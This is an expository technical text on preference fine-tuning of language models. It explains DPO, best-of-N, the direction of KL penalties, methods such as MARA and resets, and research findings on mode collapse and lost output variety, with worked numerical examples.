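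In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO on the AlpacaFarm dataset, and both the preferred and the rejected replies became less likely. With the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and the UltraFeedback dataset, the preferred replies became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. They attribute the difference to the larger model and to pairs whose replies were less alike, such as one from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5.

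Developers often add an SFT loss on the preferred reply to keep its likelihood high, as Meta did for Llama 3.1 and NVIDIA did for Nemotron. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) questioned whether a high likelihood is worth preserving. The researchers trained models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with DPO and two related losses, then compared the models' replies with those of GPT-3.5 on 433 prompts. Neither a higher likelihood for preferred replies nor a larger gap in likelihood between preferred and rejected replies reliably raised the win rate, and very large gaps went with lower win rates. Higher likelihood did go with better recall of facts, while slightly lower likelihood went with more varied output. A reward model judged the comparisons, so its biases may have affected the win rates.

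If every rater prefers the same reply, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected replies grows. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), one of the losses that Shi and colleagues tested, avoids this by using a squared error that sets a fixed target for the gap.

The same kind of loss can work without human comparisons. In self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), described by Zeng and colleagues, the preferred reply is an SFT example and the rejected one is a sample from the current model. This pushes the model away from bad replies, which SFT alone does not do. But the model is still trained to match the people who wrote the examples. If 5 per cent of their replies include wrong advice, a model that matches them perfectly will also give wrong advice in 5 per cent of its replies.

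### Best-of-N

Best-of-N samples $N$ replies and returns the one the reward model scores highest, without training the policy. For the laptop message, the chance that 16 samples from the base model include a helpful reply is $1 - 0.85^{16}$, or 93 per cent.

We can measure how far this selection moves the distribution. Rank all possible replies by reward and let $u$ be the share of the reference model's probability that lies below a given reply. A single sample has a uniformly distributed $u$, while the best of $N$ has the density $N u^{N-1}$. If there are no ties, the KL divergence from the reference model is therefore

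$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\, du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

This is an upper bound when the number of distinct replies is limited. For $N = 16$ the bound is 1.84, and the exact value for the laptop message is 1.62. The expected reward rises from 0.145 to 0.915. Reward training to the exact optimum, with $\beta$ set to give the same KL, would give a slightly higher expected reward of 0.925.

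Best-of-N also limits the effect of some errors in the reward. It can make a reply at most $N$ times as likely as before, so gibberish with a probability of one in a billion stays extremely rare, however high its mistaken score. This limit does not protect against errors in scoring common replies. If raters scored wrong advice above the checklist, choosing the best of 16 samples would give wrong advice 93 per cent of the time, because the base model gives wrong advice as often as it helps.

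The main drawback is that every answer takes 16 times as much generation. Developers can do the extra generation just once by sampling in advance and running SFT on the selected answers.

### Why sampling and negative examples speed up training

In theory, RLHF, DPO and well-weighted SFT can all reach the same optimum, given unlimited computation and data that covers every reply. Tajwar and colleagues studied what matters when those conditions don't hold. They compared methods by whether they use on-policy sampling, where the current model generates new replies during training, and whether they use a negative gradient, where the update directly lowers the probability of some replies.

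| Method | On-policy sampling | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | Yes |
| DPO | No | Yes |
| SFT on preferred replies | No | No |
| Best-of-N with SFT, repeated | Yes | No |

Their simplest experiment used replies of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, with a reward they knew exactly. When the best replies were rare under the reference model, training on small, fresh batches gave clearly better results than training on large batches that went stale. The difference was much smaller when the best replies were already common. Among methods that used only stored data, those with a negative gradient found better policies, and their advantage was also larger when good replies were rare.

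The same pattern appeared with language models and rewards based on length. When the reward favored shorter replies, PPO improved faster with fresher samples, and DPO clearly beat SFT trained on the preferred replies. These choices made little difference when the best length was the average length in the data, about 203 tokens. Running DPO on new samples, which combines the two properties, did better than either property alone when the best length was far from the usual one.

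The results also held in full-scale tests. On AlpacaFarm, training on more recently generated samples led to higher rewards. On both AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback, DPO improved on the reference model more than SFT on preferred replies did. But the models had only 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and reward models judged the replies instead of people. The study also did not vary the quality of the reward model used in training, which would matter for any method that relies on it for every new sample.

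On-policy sampling helps because the training data changes as the model changes. A model that usually writes 200-token responses will occasionally write one of 150 tokens. Once training has made 150-token responses common, some samples will be only 100 tokens long, a length that a fixed dataset might hardly contain.

Negative gradients help for a different reason: they separate preferred replies from rejected ones. The two often resemble each other, so SFT on the preferred replies raises the probability of both. In tests by Tajwar and colleagues, the difference between their log-probabilities ended up close to zero under SFT. DPO directly lowers the probability of the rejected reply.

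The paper calls both properties "mode-seeking". It argues that on-policy methods are mode-seeking because they minimise a reverse KL from the optimal policy. DPO does not minimise a reverse KL, so the argument for DPO concerns where the probability goes when training makes a reply less likely. Suppose each reply has its own adjustable score and we push down "Same problem here" in the base model. The other scores rise in proportion to their current probabilities, by 0.30 for sarcasm, 0.15 for wrong advice, 0.10 for the checklist and 0.05 for the clarifying question. The replies that were already likely gain most, in this case sarcasm. The paper's lemma about negative gradients therefore guarantees a wider gap only for a suitable choice of pairs.

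For the reverse KL, the paper gives exact formulas for one training step. If $p$ is the current distribution and $q$ the target, the step changes each reply's score, per unit of learning rate, by

$$\text{forward KL: } q(y) - p(y), \qquad \text{reverse KL: } p(y)\left[\log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)\right]$$

Suppose the target gives the checklist and the clarifying question equal probability, but the current model produces the checklist four times as often.

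| Reply | Current | Target | Forward KL step | Reverse KL step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 0.20 | 0.495 | +0.295 | +0.770 |
| Clarifying question | 0.05 | 0.495 | +0.445 | +0.262 |
| All other replies | 0.75 | 0.01 | −0.740 | −1.031 |

Forward KL raises the probability of the clarifying question more than that of the checklist, because the question is further from its target. Reverse KL raises the checklist's probability about three times as much as the question's, because the model already produces the checklist more often. With enough training steps, both objectives would reach the target, where the two good replies are equally likely. Developers usually stop earlier, so the result depends on which reply each objective raises faster.

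So "mode-seeking" here describes how training updates move probability, not which imperfect model fits best. Tajwar and colleagues say the effect they describe appears even when the model can match its target.

### What receives the score

The KL penalty applies to each token, but a reply gets a single reward, which has to be divided among its tokens. PPO divides it using the value model's estimates, while GRPO gives every token in a reply the same advantage. With GRPO, training on a good reply that contains one false sentence therefore makes that sentence more likely along with the rest.

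InstructGPT's training treated each prompt as a separate task that ended with the reply, which penalises replies whose benefits come later in the conversation. In the laptop example, the raters' scores slightly favoured the checklist over the clarifying question. Suppose the laptop ends up working in 50 per cent of conversations that begin with the checklist and 70 per cent of those that begin with the question. With these success rates as the rewards, $\beta = 0.1$ and the same reference model, the optimal policy asks the question 3.7 times as often as it gives the checklist. With the raters' scores as the rewards, it gives the checklist 5.4 times as often as it asks the question.

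*CollabLLM* (2025) trains a model with a reward based on how the conversation goes after a candidate reply. A second language model plays the user to simulate that conversation. A useful question can therefore earn a high reward even if it solves nothing by itself. Scoring replies this way requires generating many more tokens, and the model may learn to suit simulated users who are more patient or forthcoming than real ones.

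### The order of stages in open models

Current recipes use several of these methods in sequence. In a March 2026 talk, Lambert compared the approximate amounts of data used for InstructGPT and Tülu 3, the open model that answered the question about the president in 2006.

| Stage | InstructGPT (2022) | Tülu 3 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT examples | 10,000 | 1 million |
| Preference data | 100,000 | 1 million |
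| Prompts for reinforcement learning | 100,000 | 10,000 |

InstructGPT used its comparisons to train a reward model, which scored replies in the last stage. Tülu 3 used its comparisons for DPO and ended with RLVR. SFT comes first because it needs no samples from the model and makes useful replies common enough to compare. DPO can then train on stored pairs, which takes little compute. RLVR comes last because it learns only from prompts on which some of the model's samples are correct.

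Olmo 3, a later family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, also went through SFT, DPO and RLVR, but with more emphasis on RLVR. Reinforcement learning for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 took about 28 days on 224 GPUs, and Lambert reports that performance was still improving when the team had to stop.

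## Why reward-trained models concentrate on few replies

After reward training, a model often answers a prompt with nearly the same reply every time, even when other replies would be as good. On problems with a checkable answer, this loss of variety appears in pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Reward training usually raises pass@1, but when k is large, the trained model often scores no higher than the model it started from, and sometimes scores lower.

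Researchers have attributed the concentration on few replies to the direction of the KL divergence, the target distribution that the objective defines, and the path training takes towards that target. These explanations lead to different remedies, respectively a new penalty, a new reward and a new training procedure.

### The case against reverse KL

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) identify reverse KL as a primary cause in *The Choice of Divergence*. They built a model that wrote database queries in five recognisable styles, trained it with a reward, and sampled 32 answers to each question. Most answers were in a single style after training with a reverse KL penalty, whereas the model kept more of its styles with forward KL.

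The DPH-RL method sorts the prompts before training begins. The reference model answers each prompt eight times, and a prompt counts as mastered if enough of the answers are correct (six for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct). The program then draws one more answer to each mastered prompt, and the prompt still counts as mastered only if this answer is also correct.

On the mastered prompts, the model trains only on a forward KL from the reference model, with no reward. Apart from a constant, the loss on a stored answer $a$ is $-\eta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)$, where $\eta$ is a weight. On the other prompts, the model trains on the reward with no KL penalty.

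Li and colleagues trained Llama on Bird, a collection of database questions, and tested it on Bird and a second collection, Spider. The baselines were GRPO without a penalty, DAPO (a variant of GRPO, also without a penalty) and training with a reverse KL penalty. The table gives the percentage of questions solved by one greedily decoded answer and by at least one of 16 samples.

| Training | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, greedy | Spider, pass@16 |
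|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| DAPO | 60.0 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| DPH-RL with forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |

The three baselines still solved only about 85 per cent of the problems that the model could solve before training. Two of them had no KL penalty, so a model can lose the ability to solve problems without reverse KL. On Bird, forward and reverse KL gave almost the same pass@16.

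The evidence against reverse KL is stronger on unfamiliar tasks. Li and colleagues tested the database-trained models on six sets of mathematics problems, with 8 to 64 attempts at each problem. The average score was 60.4 per cent before training. It fell to 52.6 per cent after training with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and to 48.5 per cent after training with a reverse KL penalty. DPH-RL with forward KL scored 61.0 per cent.

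However, the two methods differ in more than the direction of the divergence. The reverse KL penalty applies to the current model's samples, on prompts where the model is also trained to maximise a reward. The forward KL applies to stored answers from the reference model, on prompts that model already reliably answers correctly. Li and colleagues note that minimising this forward KL is equivalent to maximising the likelihood of the stored answers, so on those prompts DPH-RL is supervised fine-tuning on the model's earlier correct answers. InstructGPT's training similarly mixed in a likelihood loss on pretraining text. DPH-RL's success is good evidence that training on old answers helps, but it does not show what a forward KL penalty would do on prompts where the model is also trained on a reward.

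Rehearsing a small number of prompts was enough to help. In one run, a prompt counted as mastered only if all eight sampled answers were correct, which left 692 of 8,958 prompts for rehearsal. With the related Jensen–Shannon divergence, the model still reached a pass@16 of 87.2 on Spider. When every prompt was used for both rehearsal and reward training, pass@16 rose to 90.3 on Spider and 76.6 on Bird, but the greedy score on Bird fell to 57.4, below GRPO's. So rehearsal can also limit the gains from the reward.

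The cleanest evidence about the effect of the divergence itself comes from DPH-RL runs in which Li and colleagues used α-divergences, which range from reverse KL at $\alpha = 0$ to forward KL at $\alpha = 1$. Pass@16 on Spider was 80.1, 82.5 and 83.6 for $\alpha$ of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, compared with 85.7 for forward KL. The gradients may explain this pattern. Let $u$ be the current probability of a stored answer divided by its probability under the reference model. The gradient pushes up the answer's log-probability with a weight of $(u^{1-\alpha} - u)/\alpha$ for an α-divergence and a weight of 1 for the forward KL loss. If the probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, the weights for the three α-divergences are 0.08, 0.18 and 0.49, so forward KL pushes hardest to restore answers that the model has almost stopped giving.

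### What a forward KL penalty does to the target

KL and α-divergences are both examples of f-divergences, which have the form

$$D_f(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)$$

for a convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$. Choosing $f(u) = u \log u$ gives the reverse KL, and $f(u) = -\log u$ gives the forward KL. If we use $D_f$ as the penalty on expected reward and set the derivative to zero, the optimum satisfies

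$$r(y) - \beta f'\!\left(\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right) = \Lambda$$

where $\Lambda$ is the same for every reply. With reverse KL, this gives the familiar exponential formula. With forward KL, GX-Chen and colleagues obtain a different family of targets:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

The constant $\Lambda$ is larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the laptop message, the checklist has a reward of 1.0, the clarifying question 0.9 and all other replies 0. With these rewards, the two penalties give the following optima.

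| Penalty | β | Checklist | Clarifying question | The other three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.16 | under 0.001 |
| Forward KL | 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Reverse KL | 0.01 | 0.99998 | 0.00002 | effectively 0 |
| Forward KL | 0.01 | 0.987 | 0.005 | 0.008 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, a forward KL penalty, which is supposed to be mode-covering, leaves fewer clarifying questions and more useless replies than a reverse KL penalty. Forward KL makes the model cover the reference model's replies, and 85 per cent of those are useless. At $\beta = 0.01$, it preserves more clarifying questions than reverse KL, but they make up only one reply in 200.

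Several researchers have changed the divergence to try to keep replies more varied. In 2023, Wang and colleagues introduced f-DPO, which replaces the reverse KL behind DPO with a general f-divergence. As in ordinary DPO, the constant that depends only on the prompt cancels when the loss compares two replies to the same prompt. Changing the divergence also changes the target distribution, so differences in the results may not come from mode-covering behaviour during the fit.

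An f-divergence can instead measure the model's distance from a fixed target, as in work by Go and colleagues (2023) on aligning language models through f-divergence minimisation. Every choice of $f$ then has the same optimum if the model can represent the target. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, except for trivial rewards, the gradient of an objective that adds a forward KL penalty to the reward does not match the gradient of a forward KL from any fixed target.

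### How many peaks the target has

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the usual intuition about the two directions of KL divergence holds only for restricted families of models. In a small demonstration, they took a distribution with a separate adjustable probability for each outcome and fitted it to a target with two peaks. The fitted distribution had both peaks whichever direction they used.

GX-Chen and colleagues therefore look at the target distribution itself. In the final version of their paper, they claim that, under common settings (a low $\beta$ and equal rewards for all correct answers), both kinds of penalty "tend to specify target distributions whose mass concentrates on a single high-reward region". Their argument rests on the ratio formula for the usual reverse KL penalty, in which a reward gap of $\Delta r$ multiplies the reference model's probability ratio between two replies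 by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$.

Suppose two replies are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1. At $\beta = 0.001$, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the optimal policy gives the higher-reward reply $e^{100}$ (about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$) times as often as the other. At InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, the ratio would be about 148. Biases in human preference data can create such reward gaps between equally good replies.

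Two correct answers with the same reward keep the probability ratio they had in the reference model, so an answer that starts 15 times rarer than another stays 15 times rarer. The same is true under a forward KL penalty.

When rewards are unequal, $\beta$ determines whether the optimal policy favours the reply with the higher reference probability or the one with the higher reward. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and reference log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95. The two replies are equally likely in the optimum when $\beta$ is $0.25/1.90$, or about 0.13. As expected, the policy in their simulation favoured the reply with the higher reference probability at $\beta = 0.15$ and the one with the higher reward at $\beta = 0.10$. In the original laptop example, no $\beta$ makes the two good replies equally likely, because the checklist has both the higher reward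 and the higher reference probability.

The claim is convincing for low $\beta$ wherever rewards differ slightly. When rewards are equal, it depends on the reference model, because the target then has a single peak only if that model already gave some replies much higher probability than others.

### Rewriting the reward

If the target is the problem, a developer can define a better one. GX-Chen and colleagues do so with Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which takes only a few extra lines of code. The developer sets a threshold $\tau$ for a good reply. In each batch of samples, the program finds the good reply with the highest probability under the reference model and uses it as the anchor, $z$. Every good reply then receives a new reward:

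$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\big(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big) \quad \text{if } r(y) \ge \tau$$

Replies below the threshold keep their old rewards. A reply above the threshold gets a bonus for being rare under the reference model, and the bonus is exactly large enough to keep that rarity from lowering the reply's probability in the target distribution.

With a threshold of 0.8 and $\beta = 0.1$, the checklist is the anchor for the laptop message and keeps its reward of 1.0. The clarifying question is half as likely as the checklist under the reference model, so its reward rises from 0.9 to $1.0 + 0.1 \log 2$, or about 1.07. In the new target, these two replies each have a probability of just under 0.50, and the useless replies have a combined probability of about 0.0002.

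As a trade-off, MARA doesn't distinguish between rewards above the threshold, and it removes the standard target's protection against strange replies that the reward wrongly scores as good. Under the standard target, a gibberish string with a reference probability of one in a billion and a mistaken reward of 2 had only 0.02 per cent of the probability, but under MARA it would have a third. In practice, training would first have to sample the string, which limits the danger but doesn't remove it.

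GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on open-ended chat. They trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 10,000 English prompts from real conversations, with a reward model scoring the replies. Since there was no natural reward threshold, they set one from the upper end of the rewards in each batch. They then sampled ten replies to each test prompt and scored them with a different reward model. RLOO, one of the baselines, compares each sample's reward with the average reward of the other samples.

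| Model | Reward on test prompts | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct replies out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA raised the reward on test prompts and the variety of wording. The evidence for more varied content is weaker. The number of distinct replies has a standard error of about 0.25, so MARA's gain over RLOO is within the noise with reverse KL and more convincing with forward KL. Variety of meaning, measured by how far apart the replies lie in a text-embedding model, did not recover at all. One possible reason is that MARA equalises the probabilities of individual texts, so it can spread probability over ten differently worded checklists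 without making the content more varied.

A drug-discovery test gave a similar result. With 10,000 reward evaluations, MARA found 6,834 distinct high-scoring molecules on average, compared with 6,569 for the standard method, but its molecules did not cover a wider range of structures.

### An experiment that the target does not fully explain

In a much simpler test, GX-Chen and colleagues asked the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to choose 1 or 2 uniformly at random. They gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one run ended with a model that gave only one of the two answers. Most settled on 1, which the model had preferred before training. With MARA, many runs gave the two numbers almost equally often, and these runs gave correct answers as often as the ordinary runs.

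MARA's result fits the theory well, but the collapse of the ordinary runs does not fit as well. Both answers earn the same reward, so if the model initially writes 1 four times as often as 2, the optimum is 80 per cent 1s and 20 per cent 2s at every $\beta$. A run that ends with only 1s has overshot this optimum, and one that ends with only 2s has moved in the wrong direction. A starting model that wrote 1 almost every time could account for the runs that ended on 1, but the runs that ended on 2 must have another cause, because the optimum never reverses which answer is more common.

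### How training favours what is already common

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* describes such a cause. Suppose each reply has its own adjustable score, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and training follows the exact gradient of expected reward without a penalty. The ratio between two replies then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

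where $p$ is a reply's current probability and $a$ its advantage. Two good replies with equal rewards have the same advantage, but the more common one has the larger product. Its lead therefore grows, and the larger lead speeds up the growth.

We can follow this for the laptop message if both good replies earn 1 and the others 0.

| Point in training | Checklist | Clarifying question | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
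| Start | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2 |
| 90 per cent of replies are good | 0.86 | 0.04 | 21 |
| 99 per cent of replies are good | 0.98 | 0.01 | 126 |

The ratio of 126 arises purely from the way training moves probability, as neither expected reward alone nor the penalised objective favours it. Chance in sampling can also put the rarer reply ahead early on, which would explain the runs that settled on 2.

The paper calls the collapse inevitable and says that the ratio grows exponentially. This is too strong when rewards are equal, because the advantage of the good replies shrinks towards zero as the bad ones disappear, which slows the growth. A KL penalty also pulls the model back towards the optimum, though only weakly when $\beta$ is small.

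Blaming reverse KL is partly right, because its gradient also multiplies each reply's update by the reply's current probability. Reverse KL can therefore narrow a model during training even when its optimum is broad. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the narrowing to reverse KL's mode-seeking behaviour, but they describe a mechanism of this kind, in which training reinforces the first high-reward answer that the model finds.

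*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's current probability. The program estimates that probability from a group of samples. If a group of eight contains four checklists and one clarifying question, each with a reward of 1, each checklist's reward becomes 2 and the question's becomes 8.

The researchers tested this on a small grid with four equally good regions. GRPO put most of its probability on one region, even with an entropy bonus, while the corrected version covered all four. The correction reduced the distance from the ideal distribution from 0.028 to 0.003, but only from 0.00052 to 0.00037 in a four-dimensional version of the grid. Applying the correction to chat would require a rule for when two texts count as the same outcome. Long replies are almost never identical, so without such a rule every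 sample would have the same frequency and the correction would have no effect.

### When the best reply becomes rarer

Training can also make the best reply less likely, not just one of several equally good replies. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call this coverage collapse in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. They measure coverage by the average number of samples a model needs to produce an optimal reply, so a lower number means better coverage.

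Reward can rise in the meantime. Suppose a model gives the checklist 70 per cent of the time, the clarifying question 10 per cent and useless replies 20 per cent. This time the question is the best reply, with a reward of 1.0, and the checklist earns 0.9. The average reward is 0.73, so the advantage is 0.27 for the question and 0.17 for the checklist. Multiplying each advantage by the reply's probability gives an update of 0.027 to the question's score and 0.119 to the checklist's. Both scores rise, but the checklist's rises so much faster that the question loses probability. If we follow the exact gradient, the question falls from 10 per cent to about 6 before it starts to recover, while the average reward climbs to 0.89.

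Huang and colleagues prove that this effect can be far more severe. For any small tolerance $\varepsilon$, they construct a problem with one prompt where best-of-N with the base model needs at most six samples on average to find the best reply. They then train the model by plain policy gradient with exact gradients, so neither sampling noise nor interference between replies can be the cause. Before the model comes within $\varepsilon$ of the highest possible reward, the number of samples it needs to find the best reply grows to the order of $e^{c/\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$ for some constant $c$. The reward rises throughout this growth, then stalls for a period that is also exponentially long.

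The theorem holds for any weight on a KL penalty towards the base model. A strong penalty would keep the best reply common, but it would also stop the model from reaching the highest reward. A weak penalty acts too late to restore a reply that has become rare. At $\beta = 0.01$, a reply that has become 1,000 times rarer than in the reference model gains only $0.01 \log 1000$, or about 0.07, in penalised reward, and the gradient multiplies this bonus by the reply's tiny probability.

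To remedy this, Huang and colleagues use a strong penalty but reset the reference model to the current model at intervals. Each round then has a nearby target that is easy to reach, and the improvements add up. They prove that if every round comes close enough to its target, the final reward approaches the maximum. For most prompts, the model also gives an optimal reply at least half as often as the base model did, at every stage. On the problem where plain policy gradient fails, a simplified version of PPO with resets needs a number of steps that grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^3$ instead of exponentially.

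Resets protect the best replies but not variety. Because the effects of exact rounds add up, a hundred rounds at $\beta = 1$ give the same result as one round at $\beta = 0.01$. With the original laptop rewards, the clarifying question would have almost no probability after those hundred rounds.

The theorem shows that collapse can happen in a problem designed to cause it. It does not establish how often language models collapse, although Huang and colleagues expect the effect to persist in more complex settings. Their guarantees for full algorithms cover simplified versions of PPO and GRPO that adjust a linear layer on top of fixed features. Resets have some practical support from an earlier project they cite, ProRL, which found that a penalty towards a fixed reference could come to dominate the loss and slow training, and so reset the reference.

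### Penalties that pull the wrong way

So far we have assumed that the program computes the penalty's gradient correctly. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) show that common implementations often do not. The exact KL divergence is a sum over every possible reply, so programs estimate it from sampled tokens. With $\rho = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ for a sampled token, the two usual estimators are

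$$K_1 = -\log \rho, \qquad K_3 = \rho - 1 - \log \rho$$

Both estimates have the right average. $K_3$ is popular because it is never negative and varies less from sample to sample. But a correct average does not guarantee a correct gradient. Changing the model changes both the estimate for each token and the chance of sampling that token. A program that subtracts the estimate from the reward captures only the change in sampling, and a program that adds it to the loss captures only the change in the estimate.

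If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference model gives each 0.5, the KL divergence is 0.37 by either estimator. The table shows how strongly each version pushes down the first token's score per unit of $\beta$, next to what Shah and colleagues observed in training runs.

| Estimator and position | Push towards the reference | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ in the reward | 0.20 (correct) | Stable |
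| $K_1$ in the loss | 0 | Unstable |
| $K_3$ in the reward | −0.20 | Collapsed |
| $K_3$ in the loss | 0.40 | Stable |

Only $K_1$ in the reward gives the intended gradient. $K_1$ in the loss has no effect on average and adds noise. $K_3$ in the reward pushes this model away from the reference, because the estimate is largest for the rare token and so penalises the model for sampling it.

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on mathematics problems. Versions with the correct gradient did better both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training data. The experiments tracked accuracy and stability but did not directly measure how much variety each version preserves.

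None of the four versions is exact when the samples come from an older copy of the model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, derive the weights that correct for this. They also update the reference model repeatedly during training, and report gains of up to 6 percentage points over DAPO on competition mathematics. They changed several things at once, so these gains don't isolate the effect of updating the reference model.

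The last row of the table shows $K_3$ in the loss, the version that GRPO made popular. Its push of 0.40 is exactly the gradient of the forward KL for that token. GX-Chen and colleagues also note that GRPO may have estimated the forward KL by accident. A training run that its developers describe as using reverse KL may therefore have followed a forward KL gradient at each token, on text the model itself had written. Li and colleagues describe their reverse KL penalty as a term added directly to the loss. If they estimated it with $K_3$, they were largely comparing two uses of forward KL, and the choice of prompts and stored answers would explain more of the difference than the direction does.

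## Measured losses in variety, solution coverage and calibration

Narrowing is harmless when a user asks for the boiling point of water at sea level, which should get the same answer every time, but harmful when a user asks for ten café names and gets one name in ten wordings. Researchers measure losses in variety, solution coverage and calibration, any of which can occur without the others. Variety is how much the replies to a prompt differ. Solution coverage is how many problems a model can solve within a given number of attempts. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are right.

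### Variety within and across prompts

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared SFT, RLHF and best-of-N on summarising Reddit posts and following instructions. All the models started from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. The RLHF models were trained with PPO, and best-of-N picked the highest-scoring of 16 samples from the SFT model. Because best-of-N uses the reward model without training the policy on it, the comparison can separate the effect of the reward model from the effect of reinforcement learning.

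Kirk and colleagues measured variety by sampling 16 replies to each of 500 prompts. Per-input diversity is the variety among the 16 replies to one prompt, averaged over prompts. Across-input diversity is the variety among replies to different prompts, using one reply per prompt. A model that gives every prompt its own fixed reply has zero per-input diversity but may still have high across-input diversity. They scored both kinds by the number of distinct word sequences, by the distance between sentence embeddings (vectors that represent meaning), and by how often sentences from different replies contradict or imply each other.

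RLHF substantially reduced per-input diversity compared with SFT. It also reduced across-input diversity on some of the measures, so the RLHF models tended to produce similar kinds of text for different prompts. However, they did better than the SFT models on unfamiliar inputs, and their advantage grew as the inputs became less like the training data. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a tension between generalisation and diversity and leave open whether it is fundamental. GPT-4 judged the quality of the replies. The instruction-following SFT model had been trained on the outputs of an earlier OpenAI model, so the baseline was already less varied than human writing.

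Later work also tends to attribute much of the loss to the preference stage. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After alignment, for 40 to 79 per cent of TruthfulQA questions, all the answers fell into a single cluster of meaning. TruthfulQA questions are about facts, so a single cluster is desirable when the answers in it are correct, such as when they all say that nothing happens if you smash a mirror. The figure shows that the model's answers narrowed, but we would have to check their content to know whether anything was lost.

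SFT can narrow a model too. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compared checkpoints from shorter and longer fine-tuning on mathematics. The gap between pass@k and pass@1 roughly measures how much a model gains from repeated attempts.

| SFT checkpoint | Token entropy | Pass@1 on MATH-500 | Pass@k minus pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little training | 0.281 | 9.7 | 13.7 |
| Moderate | 0.184 | 15.2 | 15.3 |
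| Too much training | 0.024 | 15.8 | 11.2 |

Training past the moderate checkpoint raised pass@1 by 0.6 points but reduced the gain from repeated attempts by 4.1 points. Token entropy fell at every step, while the gain from repeated attempts rose before it fell, so token entropy is a poor measure of the variety of whole answers. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* likewise distinguishes variety in next-token predictions from variety in finished outputs, and finds that SFT and reward training affect the two differently.

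Fine-tuning does not always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares how similar a model's outputs are to one another with how similar the examples in the target data are to one another. Some models are more varied than the target, and SFT can bring both these and less varied models closer to it, as we would expect of maximum likelihood.

### Similar answers from different models

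The studies above compare versions of one model. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked whether models from different developers also give the same answers. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, chose 100 of them, and sampled 50 replies to each from more than 70 models. They mainly measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of two replies, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction.

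The average similarity between one model's replies to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Average similarity between different models' replies ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some replies matched word for word. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two versions of Qwen both answered "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Those two models come from the same developer, but DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o also shared whole phrases in their descriptions of iPhone cases.

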